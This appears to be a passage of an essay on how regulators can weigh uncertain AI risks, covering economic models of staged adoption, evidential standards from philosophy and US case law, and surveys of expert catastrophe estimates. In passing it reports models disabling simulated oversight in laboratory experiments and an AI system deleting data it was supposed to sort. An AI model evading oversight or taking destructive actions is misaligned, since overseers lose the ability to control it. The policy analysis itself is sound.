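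If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to weigh how much to adopt at first. Let x be the share. AI that is safe goes on to full adoption in the second period. So does harmful AI that has escaped notice, at a net loss of 3. If the planner has noticed the harm, adoption stays at x, for a loss of 3x. The expected total is:

x(1 − 4p) + 0.9 × [(1 − p) − 3p(1 − x) − 3px²]

If p is the chance of harm, adopting slightly more when adoption is nearly full changes the expected payoff by 1 − 6.7p per unit, so adopting fully at once is best only if p is below about 15%. Above that, the best share to adopt in the first period is (1 − 1.3p) ÷ 5.4p, which is 69% when p is 20% and 50% when p is 25%. When p reaches about 29%, even the best trial has an expected payoff of zero, and above that the planner should never adopt. The draft's formula puts this last limit at 33% because it doesn't compare the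 trial with never adopting.

| | Adopt fully at once | Adopt partly, then decide | Never adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | p below 25% | – | p above 25% |
| Learning by doing, reversible | p below 39% | – | p above 39% |
| Learning by doing, irreversible | p below 15% | p from 15% to 29% | p above 29% |

Irreversibility makes optimistic planners more careful. Those at 20% would have adopted fully without learning, but should now hold back about a third. Some pessimistic planners, those between 25% and 29%, still have a reason to run a trial that they would otherwise have refused.

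Gans also adds learning by waiting to this model and calls it "lab learning". Suppose a laboratory has an even chance of discovering the harm by the second period, however little anyone uses AI. If adoption is irreversible, the planner should then adopt at once only below about 19%. Between 19% and 40%, the planner should wait out the first period entirely and adopt if the laboratory finds nothing. There is no reason to run a trial, since the laboratory provides the information without one. If adoption is reversible, the laboratory doesn't affect the first period, and the limit stays at 25%.

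Gans expects laboratories to work well for products that behave the same way outside them, such as drugs and building materials. They work less well when the harm depends on how people respond. Students with AI tutors might lose motivation at first and then learn more. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. In the version published in *Economic Policy*, Gans (2025) still concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it.

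That conclusion is hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Gans mainly had in mind lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. In the model, damage is proportional to use, and society survives to make a second decision.

### A speed limit that moves

People learn about AI both ways, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them. In the model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. It learns more as it scales up and as time passes. A regulator learns too, but never more than the company. The company cares less than society about the harms, or gains more than society from success.

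Koh and Sanguanmoo study an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a ceiling on the level of the technology, adjusting it as evidence comes in. The company can do as it likes below the ceiling and pays no tax. The regulator sets the ceiling at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it knows now.

Their first theorem is that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company learns and however strongly it favours risk. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator cannot do better than to choose the level directly. If the company does know more, it may stop below the ceiling. The company is keener on the technology than society is, so anything that persuades it to hold back would also persuade society. The regulator therefore benefits from the company's private knowledge without having to extract it.

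The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep its word. Other policies can initially match the speed limit's guarantee, for instance by adding payments below the ceiling. But the regulator would later see a better way to continue and want to change the terms. If the technology has a finite number of levels, only the speed limit both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to abandon it. Companies can then plan on the policy staying in place, even though the ceiling will move.

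The theorems do not determine where to put the ceiling. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, but the model assumes that everyone starts with the same probability that the technology is harmful. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave it to democratic debate to decide how high the ceiling should be, who sets it and how to enforce it. They add that slower scaling can also be worthwhile because it allows time to make the technology safer.

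Koh and Sanguanmoo also doubt that it is time for a limit. In 2023, public figures signed an open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI systems, partly so that people could learn more first. They write that, with hindsight, the letter "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal.

A record without disasters is stronger evidence of safety if a harmful technology would probably have revealed itself by now. Suppose someone initially put the chance that a technology is harmful at 25%. If a harmful technology would have had a 50% chance of revealing itself since then, the lack of a disaster should lower their estimate to about 14%. If that chance was only 5%, the estimate should fall only to about 24%. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, makes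 a similar point. When harms are rare and extreme, such as an engineered pandemic, companies grow more optimistic as long as nothing happens, and without a hard limit they may continue long after society would want them to stop.

The remark about scaling is stronger. Developers learned things from larger models that they could hardly have learned from smaller ones, including how well AI finds flaws in software. A pause would have delayed both that knowledge and the risk.

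### Does the danger show itself in time?

In Gans's model, even the smallest worthwhile trial covers about 41% of the economy, because a small trial reveals little. A pilot covering 5% would miss the harm 19 times out of 20.

The advice is very different if a small trial is enough to reveal the harm. With the same benefits and damages, and adoption still irreversible, a 5% pilot that always reveals the harm is worth running even if the chance of harm is as high as 77%. If the harm shows only at full adoption, a pilot provides no information and the limit returns to 25%. The limit is also 25% if a pilot can cause the entire damage by itself, because starting small then doesn't reduce the damage.

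Policies built around trials depend on mistakes being reversible. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends that regulators first decide whether a system can go straight to the public or must pass through a sandbox, a restricted test environment. They would then use the test results to release or withdraw it. Gans (2024), in the newspaper-style essay *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, also prefers small experiments to a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit them.

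For many ordinary harms, this is reasonable. After a few weeks of limited use, developers can notice that a chatbot flatters its users or gives bad advice, and if the model runs on their own servers, they can change it or switch it off. They can't do that to copies people have already downloaded.

Deliberate misuse is harder to catch this way, because the people who would attempt it are rare. Suppose that one user in 10 million would try to make a biological weapon. A trial with 100,000 users has about a 1% chance of including one such person, while a billion users would include about 100. A trial without incidents would therefore be almost no evidence about this danger. But researchers can study it without an attacker, through their trials with novices and harmless tasks. These trials are a form of learning by waiting, or at least of learning without wider use.

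Loss of control fails the second half of the test almost by definition, since by then it is too late to stop. The first half is less clear. An AI system that lacks the ability to escape human control will not do so, even if it would with greater abilities, so years of safe use may provide little evidence about its successors. The tendency to escape can still appear before the ability, as it did in the laboratory experiments with simulated oversight that Bengio and colleagues reviewed. A developer who sees such behaviour then can still stop, but has to decide whether to do so based on a simulation.

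## How much evidence should be required before acting?

Whether a simulation is good enough evidence depends on what the developer plans to do in response. It may justify another month of testing but not cancelling the model. An evidential standard is how strong the evidence must be before someone takes a given action. Philosophers, judges and engineers have had to work out how to set one.

### The cost of being wrong

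Accepting a false hypothesis and rejecting a true one can have very different consequences. Philosophers call the risk of such errors, weighed by their consequences, inductive risk. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953), a classic paper on the subject, argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

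Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever framed the question that way.

For a choice between acting and not acting, the argument can be put as a formula. A false alarm means acting against something harmless, and a missed danger means failing to act against something harmful. Acting is the better choice when the chance of danger exceeds:

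cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed danger)

This is the break-even probability again, written to show both errors. If the errors are equally bad, the standard for acting is 50%. If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the standard falls to 1%. If a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a missed danger, it rises to 95%.

### Can scientists leave the judgement to others?

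Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, objected that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people choose what to do. Suppose tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability might be high enough to vaccinate pet monkeys but too low to vaccinate children, because the harm from wrongly accepting the hypothesis depends on how the vaccine is used.

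Rudner had already answered this objection in 1953. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, and so has still had to judge that the evidence is strong enough. This argument isn't logically decisive, because people can be 70% confident of rain without first accepting a second hypothesis about how confident to be.

Rudner's answer is stronger in practice, because a published probability depends on many smaller decisions. In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas illustrated this with studies of rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the unclear slides as cancerous makes a false alarm more likely, while counting them as healthy increases the chance of missing a real danger. Douglas recounts in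 *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that philosophers had accepted the influence of values on what scientists chose to study, but could not completely exclude values from the weighing of evidence, as they had once hoped to do. People who test AI models face similar choices, such as whether to count a half-finished laboratory procedure as a success.

Gregor Betz, another philosopher, proposed that scientists hedge their claims instead. By giving ranges or stating their assumptions, they can make claims that are as certain as the fact that Africa is larger than Australia. They then don't need to weigh the consequences of an error, because an error is practically impossible. Betz cited the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in support. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* argues that this defence fails, partly because the panel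 cannot avoid "translating" claims.

Hedging also makes a claim less informative. "AI may or may not help novices make weapons" is certainly true but useless. "In this trial, novices with this model completed two more steps than novices without it" is nearly as safe and more informative. But a legislator wants to know about real weapons and next year's models. Extending the trial's result to either adds a chance of error, and somebody has to decide how much of that chance to accept.

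Legislators need a threshold even if Jeffrey is right, because they must either pass a rule or not, whereas a scientist can just report a 3% chance of danger. Jeffrey's own example of an all-or-nothing choice is a skater on a frozen lake. A gambler can adjust a bet to match their confidence in the ice, but the skater will either fall in or not.

### Why a journal's standard is not the default

In many fields, researchers call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Rudner quoted a statistics textbook's statement that there is nothing sacred about such levels, which had become customary without rigid theoretical justification. The custom makes sense for a journal because other researchers will build on a false finding, whereas a later study may find a real effect that one study misses.

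A legislator's errors have different consequences. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of novices can complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and 20% can do it with an AI model. A trial with 50 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference less than a third of the time, even though the model doubles the success rate. If the trial found no significant effect, a journal editor could reasonably decline to announce a danger, but a legislator would be wrong to treat the result as evidence of safety.

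### How the law sets its standards

Courts have long required more proof for actions with more serious consequences. In the United States, police may briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion, but they need probable cause to make an arrest. A jury may convict only if prosecutors prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The standard rises because the state does more to the suspect at each stage, even though the suspected crime is the same. In an ordinary civil case, the side that brings a claim wins if it shows that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence.

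In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, put rough numbers on two of these standards, equating the civil one with 51% certainty and suggesting that the criminal one may require 95%. By the formula above, a 51% threshold implies that the two errors are about equally bad, and a 95% threshold implies that convicting an innocent person is 19 times as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

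The court also described a scientific fact as at least 95% certain, but a 5% significance level does not mean that. It only limits how often the test flags harmless substances. If 2% of tested substances are harmful and the test catches 80% of those, a flagged substance has only about a 25% chance of being harmful.

The case was about lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in steps over five years. Refiners and makers of lead additives argued that the agency first had to prove actual harm, and one of them added that it had to show at least that harm was probable. The court upheld the rule by five votes to four.

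The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town that it never hits. Danger combines probability and severity, so a small chance of great harm can count as much as a larger chance of lesser harm. The judges wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is inversely proportional to the harm. Similarly, the break-even probability halves when the harm doubles.

Rigorous proof was also impossible to obtain. Nobody had yet spent a lifetime breathing lead at current levels, and researchers could not find an unexposed population for comparison. People also took in lead from food and old paint, and for ethical reasons researchers could run only limited experiments on humans. The court therefore let the agency draw on trends, imperfect data and theory, though not on "hunches or wild guesses".

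Four years later, in the Benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1 without finding that workers faced a significant risk at 10. Its policy was to presume that no dose of a carcinogen is safe unless somebody clearly proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

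The Supreme Court also split five to four. Four of the five justices in the majority agreed that the law required a finding of significant risk. Three of them added that OSHA had to show such a risk was more likely than not. They did not require scientific certainty, and they allowed OSHA to err towards overprotection if reputable scientists supported its assumptions. They considered a one-in-a-billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, but said a one-in-1,000 chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be significant.

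OSHA might have been able to meet this standard. An industry witness had estimated that exposure at the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that is at most about one death per 2,000 workers. OSHA had rejected the figure without producing its own. It later estimated the risk, and in 1987 it adopted the same limit of 1 part per million that it had first issued nine years earlier.

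The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. Both courts accepted uncertain evidence. One upheld the EPA's finding of significant risk, and the other required OSHA to make such a finding, which it had skipped. The phrase "more likely than not" applies to the claim that a significant risk exists, so the harm itself can be improbable. A risk as small as one in 1,000 can be significant.

This standard can still give odd results. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a chemical kills one worker in 100 and an 80% chance that it is harmless. The average risk is one in 500, twice that of a chemical known to kill one worker in 1,000. A strict reading of the standard allows a rule against the second chemical but not the first. Catastrophic risk from AI resembles the risk from the first chemical, because people disagree about whether the danger exists, but the harm would be very large if it does.

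### Must critics show marginal risk first?

Some opponents of AI rules want evidence of marginal risk before anyone regulates. Marginal risk is the risk an AI system adds beyond what people could already do without it. For example, a chatbot that lists the symptoms of anthrax adds no marginal risk, because people can already find them in a library.

A rule on AI models can prevent only the harm that the models add, so its cost should be compared with that harm rather than with the total damage from scams or disease. Demanding evidence of added harm also improves research, because it calls for a comparison group that has the internet but no model.

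The choice of baseline matters, however. Suppose each of ten successive models raises novices' success rate by a fifth. If researchers compare each model only with the one before, none looks alarming, yet by the tenth, novices are about six times as likely to succeed as they were at the start.

Ethyl, which made lead additives, made a similar argument in court, saying the EPA should consider lead from petrol apart from all other lead. The D.C. Circuit replied with an example. Airborne lead might add 30 micrograms to every 100 grams of a person's blood, which would be harmless by itself, but if food adds another 30, the total of 60 is a definite threat to health. Under Ethyl's approach, the agency could hardly ever have regulated any source, because almost none was dangerous alone. But the court did consider petrol's contribution relevant to whether a rule on petrol would help, and it accepted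 that this contribution had to be significant.

The word "first" also matters, because if critics must show marginal risk before any rule applies, missing evidence means no rule. Developers hold much of the evidence, so this requirement gives them little reason to produce or publish it. The requirement also fits misuse better than loss of control, because people can already attempt to make weapons without AI, while the risk of losing control of an AI system doesn't exist until someone builds the system.

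### Must developers show safety first?

In some industries, the company has to show that its system is safe. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the 1990s, after a disaster on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. In the Benzene decision, the U.S. Supreme Court noted that Congress had sometimes made companies prove that a substance was safe, but had not done so in the workplace safety law. American legislators can therefore choose who bears the burden of proof.

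*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) applies the idea to a scenario in which the US government takes over the development of AI that can match humans at all cognitive tasks. The project would have to present a safety case at formal checkpoints before moving to the next stage.

Putting the burden of proof on developers gives the job of producing evidence to those best placed to do it. But if no one knows how to show that a system is safe, the requirement is in effect a ban. The United Nations panel's findings suggest that no one knows how to show this for highly autonomous AI. Some supporters want a ban, but they should then defend the requirement by the standard a ban has to meet.

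Anthropic took an intermediate position in May 2025, when it strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold in its policy. A model crosses that threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The company added filters against weapons-related requests and tightened security against theft of the model, and it called the step provisional.

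Anthropic's standard for ruling out the need for stricter protection was achievable. Its earlier models had met it, and the company also ruled out that Opus 4 needed the next, still stricter level. The filters were narrow enough to affect few users, so adding them unnecessarily would have done fairly little harm. The same uncertainty would have been a much weaker reason to abandon the model.

A weakness of this arrangement is that Anthropic chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. A developer bears much of the harm from a false alarm but only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, so it has an incentive to demand stronger evidence of danger than the public would.

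### Setting the standard before the test

Rudner thought scientists become more objective by stating exactly which value judgements they make. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to do this for AI. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the conditions under which a system has to meet it. Testers then estimate the system's failure rate and certify the system only if that rate is low enough. Levy and Perl compare the first step to setting a speed limit, which also accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility. If the authority publishes its numbers in advance, neither side of the debate can quietly move the threshold after seeing the results.

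Levy and Perl use the example of a car's emergency braking system, and apply aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours. To show with 99% confidence that the system meets this limit just by counting failures, testers would need about 4.6 billion hours (more than 500,000 years) without a failure. Levy and Perl need far less data because they assume that certain scores inside the test follow a bell curve. They acknowledge that this assumption often fails for language models when the text contains random typing errors, and that the formal guarantee then no longer holds. In one such case, the estimate was off by only 0.17 percentage points. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but the error is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

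The tests also treat failures as random and exclude malicious attacks. They therefore don't cover weapons misuse or an AI system that undermines human control, which would not be a random failure. For catastrophic risk, the idea of fixing the standard in advance is more useful than these particular tests.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) would require institutions to state the exact claim they rely on, the evidence for it and its limits. Institutions would also have to specify what happens if the evidence falls short, such as narrowing the permitted use or withdrawing the claim. In the paper's main example, a hiring system may accurately predict how long people stay in a job, but that does not show that it measures diligence. A developer could make a similar mistake by citing a trial with novices as evidence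 that a model doesn't help trained biologists.

Mukundan and colleagues add that when the evidence supports only a range of values, regulators should ask whether the action is justified across the whole range. With a break-even probability of 1%, an estimate of 2% to 30% is precise enough. An estimate of 0.2% to 5% is much narrower but not precise enough, because it includes values below 1%.

### A reporting duty, a deployment limit and a ban

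American law often demands less evidence for milder measures. Under the Clean Air Act of the time, the EPA could limit a fuel additive because of danger alone. To ban one, it also had to find that the likely replacement would be less harmful. It needed evidence of actual harm to begin setting national air quality standards for a pollutant, which was a much more disruptive process. In the Benzene decision, the justices observed that OSHA could require monitoring and medical tests at exposures too low to justify a limit. The results would show whether the limit was too high.

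The same approach can work for AI. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that staff report a dangerous ability well before it reaches the level that would trigger a pause. Some duties need no evidence about the particular model. For example, the European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommends choosing such thresholds to fit the policy's goal. It also counts modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, along with harm that has already happened.

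Suppose again that dangerous models would do 1,000 units of harm. A reporting duty costs 1 unit and prevents 200 by giving early warning. A deployment limit, such as mandatory filters, costs 10 and prevents 800. A ban on developing the models costs 150 and prevents all the harm. The last column of the table compares each measure with the next milder one.

| Measure | Cost | Harm prevented if the models are dangerous | Better than the milder option if the chance of danger exceeds |
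|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Deployment limit | 10 | 800 | 1.5% |
| Ban | 150 | 1,000 | 70% |

Compared with doing nothing, the ban seems worthwhile above 15%. But the deployment limit already prevents most of the harm, and the ban costs another 140 units to prevent only another 200, so choosing it over the limit seems worthwhile only above 70%. If the limit prevented only 300 units, its own threshold would rise to 9%, and the threshold for choosing the ban over it would fall to 20%. People who want a ban often concentrate on showing that AI is dangerous, but their argument also depends heavily on evidence that milder measures don't work.

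The measures also differ in how easily people can undo them. An agency can end a reporting duty and keep what it has learned. It can also lift a deployment limit, although the developer may have lost customers by then. A ban on development is harder to reverse because research teams break up, so it should require more evidence. Publishing a model for download cannot be reversed, so delaying such a release should require less evidence.

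### Can weak evidence then justify anything?

With the numbers in the table, evidence that puts the chance of danger at 3% supports the reporting duty and the deployment limit but falls far short of supporting the ban. This result answers the objection that the reasoning lets a regulator impose any rule by imagining a terrible enough harm. The regulator also needs some evidence for the 3%. In the Benzene decision, the mere possibility that a worker somewhere might face some risk of cancer was not enough to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

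The objection is stronger when the size of the harm is a guess. If the possible harm is a million units and the costs stay the same, the threshold for the ban falls from 70% to 0.07%. Jeffrey compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance that God exists is enough reason to believe. The formula doesn't correct for an inflated estimate of harm, so a regulator should have to defend that estimate as carefully as the probability.

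Weak evidence can also be a good reason to do more research first. OSHA's benzene rule banned skin contact with the liquid, although studies disagreed about whether skin absorbs it. The only expert to testify on this said a simple test could answer the question. The appeals court held that OSHA had to get that answer before making an established industry change its practices. The Supreme Court left this point open and rejected the ban because OSHA had not found a significant risk. The appeals court's approach is sensible, even when the evidential standard is low, if a test is quick and could change the decision, and if little harm will happen in the meantime.

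## How should a risk be weighed when its probability is disputed?

A break-even probability is useful only if people can judge whether a danger is more or less likely than that. Some well-informed people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in five, others at about one in a thousand, and others think no number is worth stating. This is deep uncertainty, where informed people cannot agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them. Weisbach's *Introduction* (2015) to a journal issue on legal decisions lists "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as other names for it.

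### The case for ignoring the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason, and a number alone is not one. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, people would ask for the evidence.

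Forecasters often justify an estimate by counting similar cases. Insurers can do this for car accidents, but nothing like extinction from AI has ever happened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that proposed comparisons, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

People can sometimes estimate a risk's probability from a tested theory instead of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid strike that threatened civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones occur. No comparable theory exists for technical progress or for how governments will respond to it.

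That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not settle who is right, because skill at predicting elections may not carry over to AI. Ordinary scoring also barely penalises people who exaggerate rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters know the true chance of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the two forecast different events, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which is better.

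That figure depends heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would usually be enough to reveal the exaggeration. Researchers could test people on rare events this way, although a good score on earthquakes and bank failures would be only indirect evidence of skill at forecasting AI risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to something that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to err upwards. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge reasons the estimates could be too low, but they find these less persuasive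 and put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions.

They still favour government policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They oppose restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make extinction more likely. But that claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. If such forecasts are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would backfire.

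### Evidence before the first disaster

People can sometimes see how a disaster would happen before it has happened. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, gives the example of Mount St. Helens, which geologists expected to erupt even though it had not erupted in over a century. The group also argues that the FBI had enough information to foresee attacks like those of 11 September 2001, although nobody had ever deliberately flown a plane into a skyscraper.

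The volcano is a poor comparison for AI, because geologists could study the mountain's history and the eruptions of other volcanoes. The terrorist attacks are a closer match, but hindsight makes that warning stand out from others that came to nothing. Still, both examples show that evidence about how a harm could occur can be a reason to act. For AI, such evidence includes the experiments in which models disabled simulated oversight.

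In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies to Narayanan and Kapoor by splitting the catastrophe into three steps. Researchers would have to build AI that is generally more capable than humans, its goals would have to conflict with human interests, and it would have to displace humanity. Each step has partial precedents. Machines already beat people at chess, an AI system deleted data that it was supposed to sort quickly, and invasive species have driven native ones extinct. Tokson would estimate a probability for each step and multiply the three probabilities.

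Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying also compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three steps has a chance between 10% and 50%, the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0.1% to 12.5%. Estimating each step separately may still help people find which step they disagree about.

A decision can imply a probability even when the decision-maker refuses to state one. Farber (2011), in *Uncertainty*, criticises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission for leaving terrorist attacks out of its environmental impact statements because it could not quantify the risk. The statements would have read the same if the commission had put the risk at zero. Similarly, a legislator who rejects a rule that would break even at a 1% chance of harm is acting as if the chance is below 1%, unless they have some other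 objection.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that the people burdened by a rule deserve a justification they can accept. This is a serious argument against burdensome restrictions, but a government also owes a justification to the people it leaves unprotected.

### How far apart are the estimates?

The largest published survey to ask AI researchers for these probabilities was conducted in October 2023 and appeared in October 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading journals or conferences. The median chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Tokson writes that a majority of experts put the chance at 10% or more, but the share ranged from 41% to 51% across the three wordings, and only one produced a majority.

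Wording had a much larger effect on another question. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. The two achievements are almost the same, so the 69-year gap is a reason to be wary of the same researchers' answers about extinction.

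Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined because he thought many questions took the perspective of people who fear catastrophe. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but worried people may still have been keener to answer. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the group behind the survey ran it again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

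A larger survey did not ask for probabilities. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. When asked what worried them most about AI, only 3% of researchers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that asking for probabilities hides the uncertainty and variety of scientists' views. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the responses they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

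The two surveys are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about fraud or unemployment. Asking people what worries them most doesn't measure how likely they think other risks are.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides the most recent panel estimates. AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered its questions in May and June 2026. It defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates under slow progress, where AI is merely a capable assistant in 2030, and under rapid progress, where by then it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

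| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The dispute about catastrophe may therefore be partly a dispute about the speed of progress, which people can check much sooner. Experts and superforecasters also disagreed less about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%.

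Definitions of catastrophe vary a lot between studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts judged 18 of these risks more than 10% likely to be catastrophic within five years. These figures sound far more alarming than the institute's, but the study used a lower threshold for catastrophe.

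Medians also don't show the most extreme estimates. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. Both groups should support a measure that breaks even at a probability of 0.1%, but they will disagree about one that breaks even at 1%.

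AI models' estimates of the risk are not much help. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes asking 241 models a question from Grace and colleagues' survey. The median answer from the researchers they surveyed had been 5%. Models learn from human writing, including articles about such surveys, so their answers are nothing like 241 independent estimates.

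### Choosing without an agreed probability

Sunstein (2024), in *'We simply do not know'*, describes bounded uncertainty, in which people know a range but not where in it the truth lies. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits are worth between $150 million and $5 billion, a regulator should adopt it without knowing more. The choice is harder when the rule would be worthwhile in only part of the range.

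The deployment limit and the ban from the earlier example illustrate this. A dangerous AI would do 1,000 units of harm. The limit causes a loss of 10 units and prevents 800 units of that harm, while the ban causes a loss of 150 and prevents all of it. Suppose three credible risk models put the chance that the AI is dangerous at 0.1%, 2% and 20%. The table shows the loss from each option if the AI is safe or dangerous, and the expected loss under each risk model.

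| Option | If safe | If dangerous | At 0.1% | At 2% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 200 |
| Deployment limit | 10 | 210 | 10.2 | 14 | 50 |
| Ban | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 | 150 |

Averaging means giving each model a weight and choosing the option with the lowest average loss. With equal weights, the average chance of danger is about 7.4%, and the average losses are 74 without a rule, 25 with the limit and 150 with the ban, so the limit is best. But nine-tenths of that 7.4% comes from the model with the highest estimate. If legislators reject that model as not credible, the average chance drops to about 1%, and having no rule becomes slightly better than the limit.

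Sunstein calls the principle behind equal weights essentially arbitrary. Not knowing which of three models is right is no evidence that they are equally likely.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, whatever the probabilities. The worst cases here are losses of 1,000, 210 and 150, so maximin selects the ban. It would do so even if everyone agreed that the chance of danger was one in a billion.

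The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to special cases in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), building on the work of John Rawls. In his version, the rule applies only when people have no reliable probabilities, the options they reject have outcomes they could hardly accept, they care little about what they give up by choosing the safe option, and the threat is realistic. A ban on AI development probably fails the third condition. Sunstein expects that eliminating the worst-case scenarios of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth.

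The conditions would fit a measure that costs 1 unit and prevents all the harm. It has the best worst case and the lowest average loss, and no other option does better under any of the three models. It is the best choice under all the rules, but almost anyone would choose it anyway. Sunstein discusses the objection that maximin is trivial in such cases, and these cases offer little guidance for harder ones. Gardiner thought a reasonable case could be made for applying his conditions to genetically modified crops, an example that Sunstein considers badly out of date.

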